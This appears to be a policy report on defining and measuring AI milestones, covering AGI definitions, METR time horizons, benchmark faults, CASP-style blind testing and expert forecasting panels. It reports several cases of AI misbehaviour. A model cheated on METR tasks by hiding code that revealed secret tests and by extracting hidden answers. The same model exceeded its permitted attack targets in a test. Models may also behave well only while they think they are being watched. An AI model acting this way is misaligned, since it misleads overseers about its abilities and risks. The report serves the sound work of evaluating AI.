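- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

Each level has a narrow and a general version. A chess program can be superhuman in the narrow sense, while a general system is rated at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues classed ChatGPT and its competitors as Emerging AGI. These systems were competent at short essays and simple coding, but not at most other tasks. No public system had reached Competent AGI, the level that best matched many earlier definitions of AGI.

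The ladder has a clear comparison group but no fixed list of tasks, and "most" could mean 51% or 90%. Morris and colleagues acknowledged that classifying systems unambiguously would require a standard benchmark, which did not yet exist.

Google DeepMind returned to the problem in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Its framework draws on psychology and neuroscience to compare systems with people across ten cognitive faculties, producing a profile of strengths and weaknesses. The comparison group is a demographically representative sample of people, whereas the 2023 ladder used skilled adults, so results on one cannot simply be converted into results on the other. Many of the necessary tests were still missing, and Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a contest to build them on Kaggle, a platform for data-science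 competitions.

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this with a number, they divide it into ten abilities worth 10% each, using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on human ability tests. A system must score 100% to count as AGI.

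| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

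Newer models have overtaken GPT-5, so its score doesn't reflect the frontier in 2026. The table still shows how the method works. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4 overall, but no higher in long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something new and keep it.

The total depends heavily on the weights. If memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score about 51%. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power, but their method adds the ability scores together. Using the lowest of the ten scores as the total would fit the comparison better, but it would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero and hide all the progress between them. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and recommend publishing the whole profile of scores along with the total.

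Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give examples but do not supply a fixed dataset. Anyone can assess a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This should keep the definition useful for longer, but two assessors may arrive at different scores. Readers are left to decide whether an assessor's judgement is reasonable, which is too loose a standard for an official declaration.

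The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published its AI Capability Indicators in 2025. They rate AI on nine scales, including language; problem solving; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory. Each scale has five levels, and the highest corresponds to full human ability. Some of the scales cover physical skills such as manipulating objects, which neither Morris and colleagues nor Hendrycks and colleagues require for AGI.

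The differences matter most for an uneven system, such as one that outperforms every mathematician, retains nothing new between sessions, and otherwise performs like a capable adult.

| Scheme | Classification | Is it AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Superhuman at mathematics; probably Competent on most other tasks | Arguable |
| DeepMind's 2026 framework | A profile with a peak in mathematics and a low point in memory | No single verdict |
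| A Definition of AGI | At most 90%, with 10% for mathematics and nothing for memory storage | No |
| OECD indicators | High on problem solving, lower on knowledge, learning and memory | No single verdict |

Judges could disagree about whether the system qualifies under the Levels of AGI. It would pass the rule about "most" tasks, but Morris and colleagues also consider the ability to learn new tasks a prerequisite for generality. One judge could say the system meets that prerequisite because it learns well within a session, while another could say this doesn't count as learning because the system forgets everything afterwards.

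The OECD has no separate scale for mathematics, and its scales give no extra credit for mathematical ability above the human level. They could also partly hide the system's memory problem, because memory shares a scale with knowledge, and the system knows a great deal.

A developer could give a system a searchable file of notes from earlier sessions. Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it does, not how it does it, which favours counting the notes as part of the system. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" that hide a missing ability, and they think external search is no substitute for memory that builds up with experience. A forum can settle this by stating in the milestone's definition whether it is judging the model or the whole product, and which tools the product may use.

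### Separate milestones and prizes

A forum could track specific achievements instead of general ability. In *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues (2024) propose 18 milestones for beneficial uses of AI, including a tutor for every child in the child's own language, a tool that checks journalists' drafts for errors, and a forecaster that helps displaced workers choose new careers. The group planned a prize of at least $1 million for each milestone, funded by technologists who had become rich in the computer industry.

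Most of the milestones get only a paragraph each. The "teacher's aide" milestone has possible measures, such as hours saved each week and teachers' satisfaction, but no pass mark. Another milestone calls for an important scientific breakthrough that helps with one of the UN's development goals, and people could argue for years about what counts as important. Cuéllar and colleagues suggest that research centres could work out the details.

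They worked out one prize themselves, for helping low-paid workers learn a valuable skill quickly. In the American version, full-time workers earning $30,000 a year or less take a course of three to six months. At least half must finish it, and at least half of those who finish must earn $15,000 more in the following year. The programme needs 100 successful trainees, with documents such as pay slips to prove their incomes. It must also show how it could expand to hundreds of thousands of people and what that would cost.

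Two judges could agree on most of this from the paperwork. A programme could qualify with 400 people starting, 200 finishing and 100 getting the raise, a success rate of one in four. But the rules don't require a comparison with similar workers who didn't take the course, so a programme that admitted unusually ambitious people, or ran during an economic boom, might qualify because of raises that would have happened anyway. The rules also don't require proof that AI made the difference, although the milestone is about an AI system. A randomised trial, which Cuéllar and colleagues recommend elsewhere for important uses of AI, would test whether the course caused the raises. To test whether AI made the difference, the trial could also compare the course with the same course without AI.

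Cuéllar and colleagues defend prizes with a list of 18 earlier ones. Judges awarded 12 in full, in a median of three years, and one in part. Two ended without a winner, and three were still running. That is a good record, but the US government alone has supported more than 1,300 such prizes, and the list is a set of examples that may leave out many forgotten failures.

Another limitation of prizes for a forum is that they encourage people to reach the milestone. That is sensible when the goal is an AI tutor, but reckless when it is a model that can design a pathogen. A forum can define a dangerous ability just as precisely, but it should pay for testing whether models have that ability, not for building one that does.

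Hendrycks and colleagues define six kinds of AI besides AGI that could serve as milestones, and some could arrive before AGI. One could engineer a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, another could attack critical infrastructure in several stages, and another could carry out all of AI research without people. A system with no long-term memory might still be able to engineer the pathogen, so a government that waited for an AGI score of 100% could miss that milestone. However, each definition is only a sentence long and would need the same work as OpenAI's research intern milestone.

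Concrete milestones give a poor picture of overall progress. Five might be reached in one year because five companies each built a specialised tool, or because one model became much more general. A ladder or profile would distinguish these cases. But it would be less help to a government deciding when to act, because a rise from 57% to 65% does not correspond to any particular risk. A forum can use both, with the profile as an indicator and the specific achievements as milestones.

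### The case against AGI as a goal

Some researchers think AGI should not be a goal at all. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, base their argument on six premises, which they present as traps that talk of AGI makes worse:

1. People mean different things by AGI, so the shared word makes them appear to agree on a goal when they don't.
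2. Vague goals produce bad science, because no experiment can refute a claim that nobody has stated precisely.
3. Deciding which abilities count as intelligence involves political, social and ethical judgements, which a purely technical definition hides.
4. Money, fashion and luck can make a goal popular even when it has little scientific or social merit.
5. A promise of generality lets developers put off decisions about what a system is for and how to test it.
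6. The pursuit of AGI excludes disciplines and communities that might have chosen other goals.

They conclude that researchers should set specific goals, pursue several goals by different methods, and involve more kinds of people in choosing them. If the field needs a unifying goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. This goal is kinder than AGI but vaguer, and the first two premises count at least as much against it as against AGI.

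Those two premises are reasons to define AGI better, but they do not by themselves show that researchers should abandon it. Hendrycks and colleagues would say they have already done much of the work of defining it. They blame the term's ambiguity for unproductive debates and shifting standards, and list abilities that anyone can test. The 33 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims that AGI is near, so people who disagree about how soon AGI will come can still agree on how to recognise it.

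The premise about values is harder to answer. Hendrycks and colleagues gave ten abilities equal weight, which makes speed at simple tasks count as much as reasoning. They also acknowledge that their examples are in English and not culturally neutral. More precision would not remove these choices, but publishing the weights lets critics propose others. Aguilera Briones similarly expects disagreement about AGI to continue, because the word "intelligence" expresses approval as well as describing something. On that view, institutions should have a fair procedure for choosing and revising definitions, since they cannot expect to discover a single true one.

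A precise definition could also make the fourth trap worse. Once an official AGI score exists, companies will try to raise it, whether or not the ten abilities are the ones people need. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues worry about this with ARC, a set of reasoning puzzles whose creator wanted to encourage more varied research. They think it has become another benchmark for companies to chase, with extra media attention.

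Defenders of a common target argue that people need one for more than research. Morris and colleagues say a shared definition makes it possible to compare models, assess risks and give policymakers clear criteria. Burnell and colleagues warn that without a clear framework, people make subjective claims and responsible governance becomes harder. A scale of levels also leaves room for disagreement about what counts as AGI. Morris and colleagues place the view that 2023's chatbots were already AGI at the Emerging level, and OpenAI's standard of outperforming people at most economically valuable work nearer the Exceptional level. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues credit them with avoiding the first trap by examining such disagreements openly.

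Much of this dispute is about which goals researchers should pursue, but a forum has to follow what companies are trying to build. Several companies say they are trying to build AGI, and a forum that refused to discuss the term would leave them to judge their own announcements. The forum can examine those announcements without endorsing AGI as a goal. When a company claims to have reached AGI, the forum could report which published definitions the system meets, which it fails, and which parts of the company's own definition are missing.

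## Measuring whether a milestone has been reached

Even when a milestone is precisely defined, testing for it can go wrong, because a model's score depends on which tasks the testers chose, what software they put around the model, and how they handled cheating by the model. METR's time horizon, one of the best-known measures of AI progress, is vulnerable to all of these problems, but METR has published enough data for outsiders to check how large some of them are.

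### From human times to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method. The researchers began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Converting data to another format by working out the rules from examples takes about an hour. Making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

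Next they timed professionals with an average of about five years' experience, who made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so times of 30, 60 and 120 minutes give a length of 60 minutes. Where there was no usable human time, researchers estimated one.

The model then attempts the same tasks. METR now runs each task six times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Software marks each run as a success or failure, and people review the runs that look like cheating.

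Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *b* is the slope, which describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and the probability is 50%. The fitting procedure finds the values of *h* and *b* that best match the successes and failures. It gives less weight to each task from a large family, so twenty versions of one puzzle don't dominate the result.

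For example, METR originally estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. At 80% success the odds are four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The two horizons are log₂(289/27) = 3.42 doublings apart, so *b* = 1.386/3.42, or about 0.41.

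Once *h* and *b* are known, the formula gives a success rate for any length of task. For an eight-hour task, *t* is 480 minutes and the success rate is about 43%. For 99% success, the odds are 99 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 99 is 4.6. Dividing by *b* gives 11.3, so the task length is 289 minutes halved 11.3 times, or about seven seconds.

The eight-hour figure is a reasonable estimate because it is less than one doubling from the measured horizon. The seven-second figure is not reasonable, because it implies that Opus 4.5 would fail more than 1% of the time on longer tasks. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average success rate rounded to 100% on METR's shortest tasks, which take people up to 30 seconds.

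The result also depends on the shape of the curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers an alternative curve, in which a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, so that P(success) = 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>. Both curves pass through 50% at 289 minutes but diverge quickly on either side.

| Task length | Logistic curve | Half-life curve |
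|---|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% | 99.97% |
| 4 minutes | 92% | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 32% |
| 40 hours | 22% | 0.3% |

The 99% horizon is seven seconds on one curve and about four minutes on the other. METR does not report a 99% horizon for any model, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. If a forum's milestone requires 99% reliability, as it might for a medical system, the forum has to test at that level directly.

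Even the 50% time horizon is easy to misread. It measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works on them, and AI agents are usually several times faster than people when they succeed. The 50% is also an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

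### Uncertainty in the human times

In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks to 228 and measured Opus 4.5 again. METR (2026) put the new horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The revision also changed the results for other models, though the models themselves had not changed. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes.

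Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human completion times. METR estimated the times for the rest, so the part of the scale that matters most for frontier models is the least grounded in data from people doing the tasks.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) questioned whether the time a task takes humans is a good guide to its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's data and found that difficulty hardly increases as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, but rises steadily outside that range. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They did not challenge the exponential trend in time horizons.

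METR's averages also leave out people who failed. In the original study, only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that counting the failures would raise models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all too long or too short by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

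Time horizon is therefore better for tracking how fast AI is improving than for deciding when a model has reached a threshold. An error that affects all models equally has little effect on the measured rate of improvement, but it can shift the date on which a forum announces that a model has reached 40 hours. A 2.3-fold error is 1.2 doublings, so with horizons doubling every four months, the announcement could come nearly five months too early or too late.

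### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like environments that come without instructions, so a system has to work out the goal and how to reach it. People can solve all of them. On September 3, 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each score was obtained with a different harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing which information the model keeps available.

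OpenAI quoted the foundation's Greg Kamradt calling Astra the best model the foundation had tested. OpenAI also claimed that Astra had saturated the benchmark, leaving almost no room for a higher score. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models.

Both results can be correct because they measure different things. The standard harness shows how Astra compares with its rivals under equal conditions, and the other harness shows what a customer might get from the best available set-up. If a forum had set its threshold at 90% without naming a harness, OpenAI could have claimed the milestone while a critic denied it, both citing the same foundation.

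Harnesses do not always matter this much. When METR moved to Inspect, the British institute's testing software, it ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. OpenAI's o3 went from 94 to 78 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 to 164, all within the existing error ranges. A forum can't know in advance how much the harness will affect a benchmark's results, so it should run at least a few models in a second harness before relying on the first.

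### When the model cheats

METR tried to measure another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it hid code in some intermediate submissions that would reveal information about the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

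| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Far beyond the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable, since a programmer who copies the answer hasn't shown that she can write the program. But a model that cheats may have been able to do the task honestly, so this rule can understate its ability. Leaving out runs with cheating removes most of the evidence about long tasks, because some of the cheating happened on those tasks. A forum could run them again after closing the loophole, although a capable model may find another one.

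The count also depends on whether reviewers detect exploits. If they miss one, they will count it as a success, and the models best at hiding exploits will appear the most capable.

### Faulty questions

Benchmarks can contain mistakes that survive for years. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, with tests that check whether a model's fix works. OpenAI audited 138 of them, mostly ones that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 make up about 16% of the whole benchmark.

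A model that solved every problem without having been trained on the answers could therefore have scored as little as 84%, which would have put a 90% threshold out of reach. But OpenAI also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems, which raises scores. The two errors don't cancel predictably, since one comes from rejecting unusual but correct solutions and the other from memorization.

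The labels on test items can be wrong too. SWE-bench Verified includes estimates of how long each problem would take an engineer. Kwa and colleagues timed people on four problems estimated to take less than 15 minutes, and the problems took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems, also had errors. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a corrected edition, which addressed errors in 42% of all its problems. The hardest level, Tier 4, shrank from 50 problems to 43. Scores from before and after the correction are not directly comparable, so a forum that had tied a milestone to the original edition would have to decide whether its threshold still meant the same thing.

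These cases also suggest looking for faults in the problems that models keep failing, as OpenAI did. A problem that the best models fail is either very hard or broken. Broken problems make little difference to the result while scores are low, but they can account for most of the remaining failures when scores are near the maximum.

### Saturation and the November update

When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected edition and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated. If the next model scores 100%, Tier 4 won't show whether it is slightly or vastly better than Astra.

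METR's tasks had nearly the same problem much sooner. METR (2026) called the enlarged set "nearly saturated" in a progress report for February 2026, within weeks of the set's release. Fitting a logistic curve requires failures to locate the point where success falls to 50%. If a model passes almost everything, a few difficult or faulty tasks determine the result. For this reason, METR warned from May that readings above 16 hours were unreliable.

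In METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that those capabilities were also getting harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. He gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

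Calibrating longer tasks takes a lot of skilled work. If four people each spend 40 hours on each of 30 week-long tasks, the total is 4,800 hours, nearly twice that of METR's original study. Many of those attempts will fail or be abandoned. Estimating the times instead takes less work, but it weakens the link to human performance that makes the measure easy to understand.

METR also added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks are closer to what a researcher does when choosing a direction, but the results depend partly on the human judges' opinions.

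### Benchmark tasks and real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do at work. He says testers choose tasks they can score automatically, which leaves out the messiness of ordinary jobs. He cites internal figures from OpenAI and Google as evidence.

OpenAI reported in November that by October its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. By these figures, the agents' 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work was no more than a few hours, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. Success also varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

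Part of the gap may come from whose working time is measured. Kwa and colleagues gave several problems from METR's own code to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. Models succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a task that takes a newcomer 40 hours would take an insider between two and eight hours, which is close to the range in OpenAI's figures. The ratio comes from only a few problems, and OpenAI's agents were not all running the same model, so this explanation is possible but unproven.

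The rest of the gap supports Naam. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear goals or irreversible mistakes. The average score was 3.2 and none scored above 8, but they estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered success by about eight percentage points. But they found that models were improving about as quickly on messier tasks as on cleaner ones, so Naam's objection is stronger against the level of METR's horizons than against their growth.

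A forum can use both kinds of evidence if it describes each correctly. METR's result supports a statement such as "the best models complete half of week-long, self-contained software tasks", but not the claim that these models can replace a software engineer for a week.

### CASP's blind test

Biologists faced a similar problem in the early 1990s, when researchers often claimed they could predict the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Many of the claims involved proteins whose shapes were already known, so nobody could be sure the known answers hadn't influenced the methods. In 1994 John Moult and colleagues started CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which has run every two years since.

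Each round of CASP depends on laboratories that have just worked out a protein's shape, or are about to, and have not published it. They give the organisers the protein's amino acid sequence and keep the shape secret. The organisers release the sequences over several months. Automated systems have about three days to predict each shape, and teams that include people usually have about three weeks. Each team can submit up to five predictions. If the shape becomes public too early, the organisers cancel that target.

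Assessors who are not competing then compare the predictions with the laboratory results. They know each team only by a number. Everyone meets at the end of the year, when the assessors present their findings and the leading teams explain their methods.

The main score, GDT_TS, comes from laying the predicted shape over the real one. It averages the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of an atom.) A prediction that places 60% of amino acids within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 90% within 4 and 98% within 8 scores 82. Moult regarded a score of about 90 as roughly comparable to a laboratory result.

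In 2020, DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold (team 427) achieved a median score of 92.4. Its median on the hardest proteins was 87, up from about 59 for an earlier version in 2018. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms for the main chain, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

The result was so good that some organisers wondered whether there had been cheating. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, had a protein whose shape his laboratory had failed to determine in ten years, so no answer could have leaked. AlphaFold's prediction let his group interpret its X-ray data.

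Moult had reason to qualify his statement that "in some sense the problem is solved". About a third of AlphaFold's predictions fell short of laboratory quality, and the test did not cover how a protein folds or most of the ways proteins combine. The organisers in effect retired a saturated test but kept the institution running. In the next round they dropped some categories and added others, including RNA and the binding of small molecules to proteins.

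CASP needed only a modest sum to continue, but in 2025 its grant from the US National Institutes of Health ran out without a renewal in place, and the organisers warned that they might have to stop. This happened even though the test had certified one of the most important results in modern biology, AlphaFold, for which DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and John Jumper had shared a Nobel Prize the year before.

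### What CASP can teach an AI forum

Unseen questions, independent assessors and a score fixed in advance would all work for AI. The equivalent of a sealed prediction is for a developer to commit to one version of a model and its harness before the test begins. Human graders can assess written work without being told its source, though a model's style might give it away.

CASP's supply of questions is harder to copy. Laboratories keep determining the shapes of new proteins for their own reasons, so CASP gets new questions with little extra work. Most AI tests need someone to invent a task and check its answer. The nearest equivalent is unpublished research. A forum could ask scientists to hold back results for a few weeks while models attempt the same questions. This would work for mathematics and some experiments, but it wouldn't produce a steady supply of tasks in translation or customer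 service.

Test tasks are also harder to keep secret with AI models. CASP's teams receive only the questions, and the answers come out after the contest ends. A proprietary AI model usually runs on its developer's computers, so the developer could keep a copy of every task and train the next model on it. METR lets outside companies run open models on its private tasks only if the companies agree to keep no data. A forum could require the same of developers, or run the tests on computers it controls.

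Unlike a protein in CASP, an AI model can also sometimes tell that it is being tested, as Chan and colleagues warned, and could behave differently as a result. A blind test doesn't prevent this, because it hides the answer from the model but not the fact that it is a test. This matters most when the milestone concerns a tendency, such as attacking systems without being asked, because a model could behave well only while it thinks someone is watching.

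Finally, participating in CASP brings prestige and carries few risks. A company might enter a forum's test of mathematical ability but decline one that could show its model is dangerous.

### A protocol for a forum

The following procedure keeps what works in CASP and guards against the errors described above.

1. **Write and check the tasks.** Two experts who did not write a task solve it independently. The forum publishes a few examples and keeps the rest secret.
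2. **Fix the conditions.** Before any run, the forum publishes the harness, the spending limit, the number of runs and its rule for cheating. The developer names the exact version of the model.
3. **Run the test twice.** One set of runs uses the forum's standard harness, and the other uses whatever harness the developer considers best. The forum reports both and says in advance which one decides the milestone.
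4. **Review the runs.** People read a random sample of successes as well as the suspicious ones, and every task that all the leading models failed.
5. **Replicate.** A second team repeats the test with its own staff and, where possible, with different tasks of the same kind.
6. **Publish.** The report gives the result with its error range, the effect of other reasonable choices, and a list of important models that the forum has not tested.

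Replication is worth the extra cost. OpenAI tested whether its models would go beyond the targets they had permission to attack, and found that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards and Astra never did. In the British institute's test of unrequested attacks on software, Astra did much worse than Sol. The two tests used different scenarios, and the institute had a pre-release version of Astra, so both results could be right. But if a forum saw only one of the tests, its conclusion about which model was safer would depend on which one it saw.

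The agreement with the developer should also guarantee publication. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to block conclusions about risk that relied on private information. METR reported no interference with its conclusions, but it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

The forum should base its verdict on the error range. It could say that a model has reached a threshold only if the whole range lies above the threshold, and has not reached it only if the whole range lies below. METR's January range for Opus 4.5 was 170 to 729 minutes, so the model would have reached a two-hour threshold and missed a sixteen-hour one. For an eight-hour threshold, the verdict would be "undetermined", and the forum would need to run more tests. Halving the width of the range takes about four times as many tasks, so the forum should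 save that effort for results near a threshold.

The error range has to include uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans and how runs are scored, as well as random variation between runs. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the treatment of cheating changed the result more than chance did under METR's standard method. When reasonable rules lead to different verdicts, the forum should report the milestone as undetermined, even if each rule on its own gives a clear answer.

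A forum also needs a rule for retiring a test before it becomes useless. It could start work on a replacement when the best model passes half the tasks, and stop using the old set for verdicts when a model passes 90% or an audit finds that more than 5% of the tasks are faulty. These numbers are a starting point. The forum should choose its own thresholds before it knows whose model they will affect. It should run both sets on the same models for one round, so that readers can tell a change in the models from a change in the tasks.

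The replacement task set has to be ready early. If the longest tasks in a set are 16 times as long as the best model's horizon, and the horizon doubles every four months, it reaches them after four doublings, or 16 months. The readings become unreliable well before then, so CASP's two-year cycle would be too slow. A forum on AI would need to add tasks continuously and report at least twice a year, which requires permanent staff and steadier funding than CASP has had.

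## Forecasts and roadmaps

A forum must estimate how good AI models will be a year or more ahead to have a harder test ready in time. It also needs forecasts for its advice, because a government that wants a law in place before a milestone may have to start years earlier. Forecasts and roadmaps both attach dates to future events, but a forecast gives the chance that something will happen, while a roadmap is a schedule that several organisations agree to work towards. Publishing a roadmap may therefore change what happens.

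### How a panel forecasts

Expert elicitation is a procedure for collecting probabilities or dates from experts, and a standing panel can repeat it indefinitely. Staff write a question with exact rules for deciding the answer. Members answer separately and explain their reasoning. Some months later they answer the same question again, with the wording unchanged, and staff score everyone once the outcome is clear. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* recommends involving decision-makers in writing the questions. Otherwise a panel may produce accurate forecasts that nobody in government needs.

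A common way to grade the answers is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For *N* yes-or-no questions it is

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, answer four questions in January about what will happen by December.

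| Question | Outcome | Ana | Ana's squared error | Ben | Ben's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model passes half of the forum's translation tasks | Yes | 95% | 0.0025 | 70% | 0.09 |
| A model reaches 99% on those tasks | No | 5% | 0.0025 | 30% | 0.09 |
| The largest data centre doubles in size | No | 10% | 0.01 | 30% | 0.09 |
| A developer reports a containment failure | Yes | 10% | 0.81 | 40% | 0.36 |
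| Brier score | | | 0.206 | | 0.158 |

Ana was closer on three of the four questions, but Ben has the better score because the penalty for her confident mistake about the containment failure was larger than the penalties for all of his errors combined.

The score also rewards honesty. If Ana believes an event has probability *q* but reports *p*, her expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term doesn't depend on what she reports, so she does best when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

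Four questions are far too few to show that Ben is the better forecaster. A forum would need dozens, and it should compare two people only on questions they both answered, because some questions are much easier than others. It also can't score a forecast about 2050 until 2050. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, suggest finding out who is accurate about the near future and then looking at what those people expect in the more distant future. This is sensible, but it assumes that people who are good at predicting next year's test scores are also good at predicting events decades away.

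The forum then has to combine the panel's answers into one figure. Murphy and colleagues consider a simple median hard to beat. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) found that most of the methods it tested on three datasets outperformed the simple average or median, though most performed very similarly to one another. A new forum could start with the median, which anyone can check, and try weighting members' answers once it has a record of their scores.

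The Delphi method adds discussion by having experts answer anonymously, read a summary of what the others wrote, and answer again. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) used a version of it to choose research topics. Of the 32 experts invited, 15 answered four open questions. The facilitators merged similar answers and returned a summary for comment. Then 12 of the experts rated each topic and method from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility.

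This kind of Delphi study would suit a forum that is deciding which questions to ask, although whoever summarizes the first round has a lot of influence over the second. A larger one, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), included 272 experts, but only nine reported working at a frontier AI company.

### The LEAP panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) already does most of what a forum's forecasting staff would do. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in June 2025 and planned to survey its members every month for at least three years. The first three surveys included 339 experts: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also has 60 "superforecasters", who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests, and about 1,400 members of the American public.

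Each survey has five or six questions, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on it. Experts answer some questions with a probability and others with three values, which they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. They receive $2,000 for a full year and can win prizes for accuracy and well-argued explanations. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a grant of $1,071,000 over two years, so a panel like this costs far less than the Office of Technology Assessment did.

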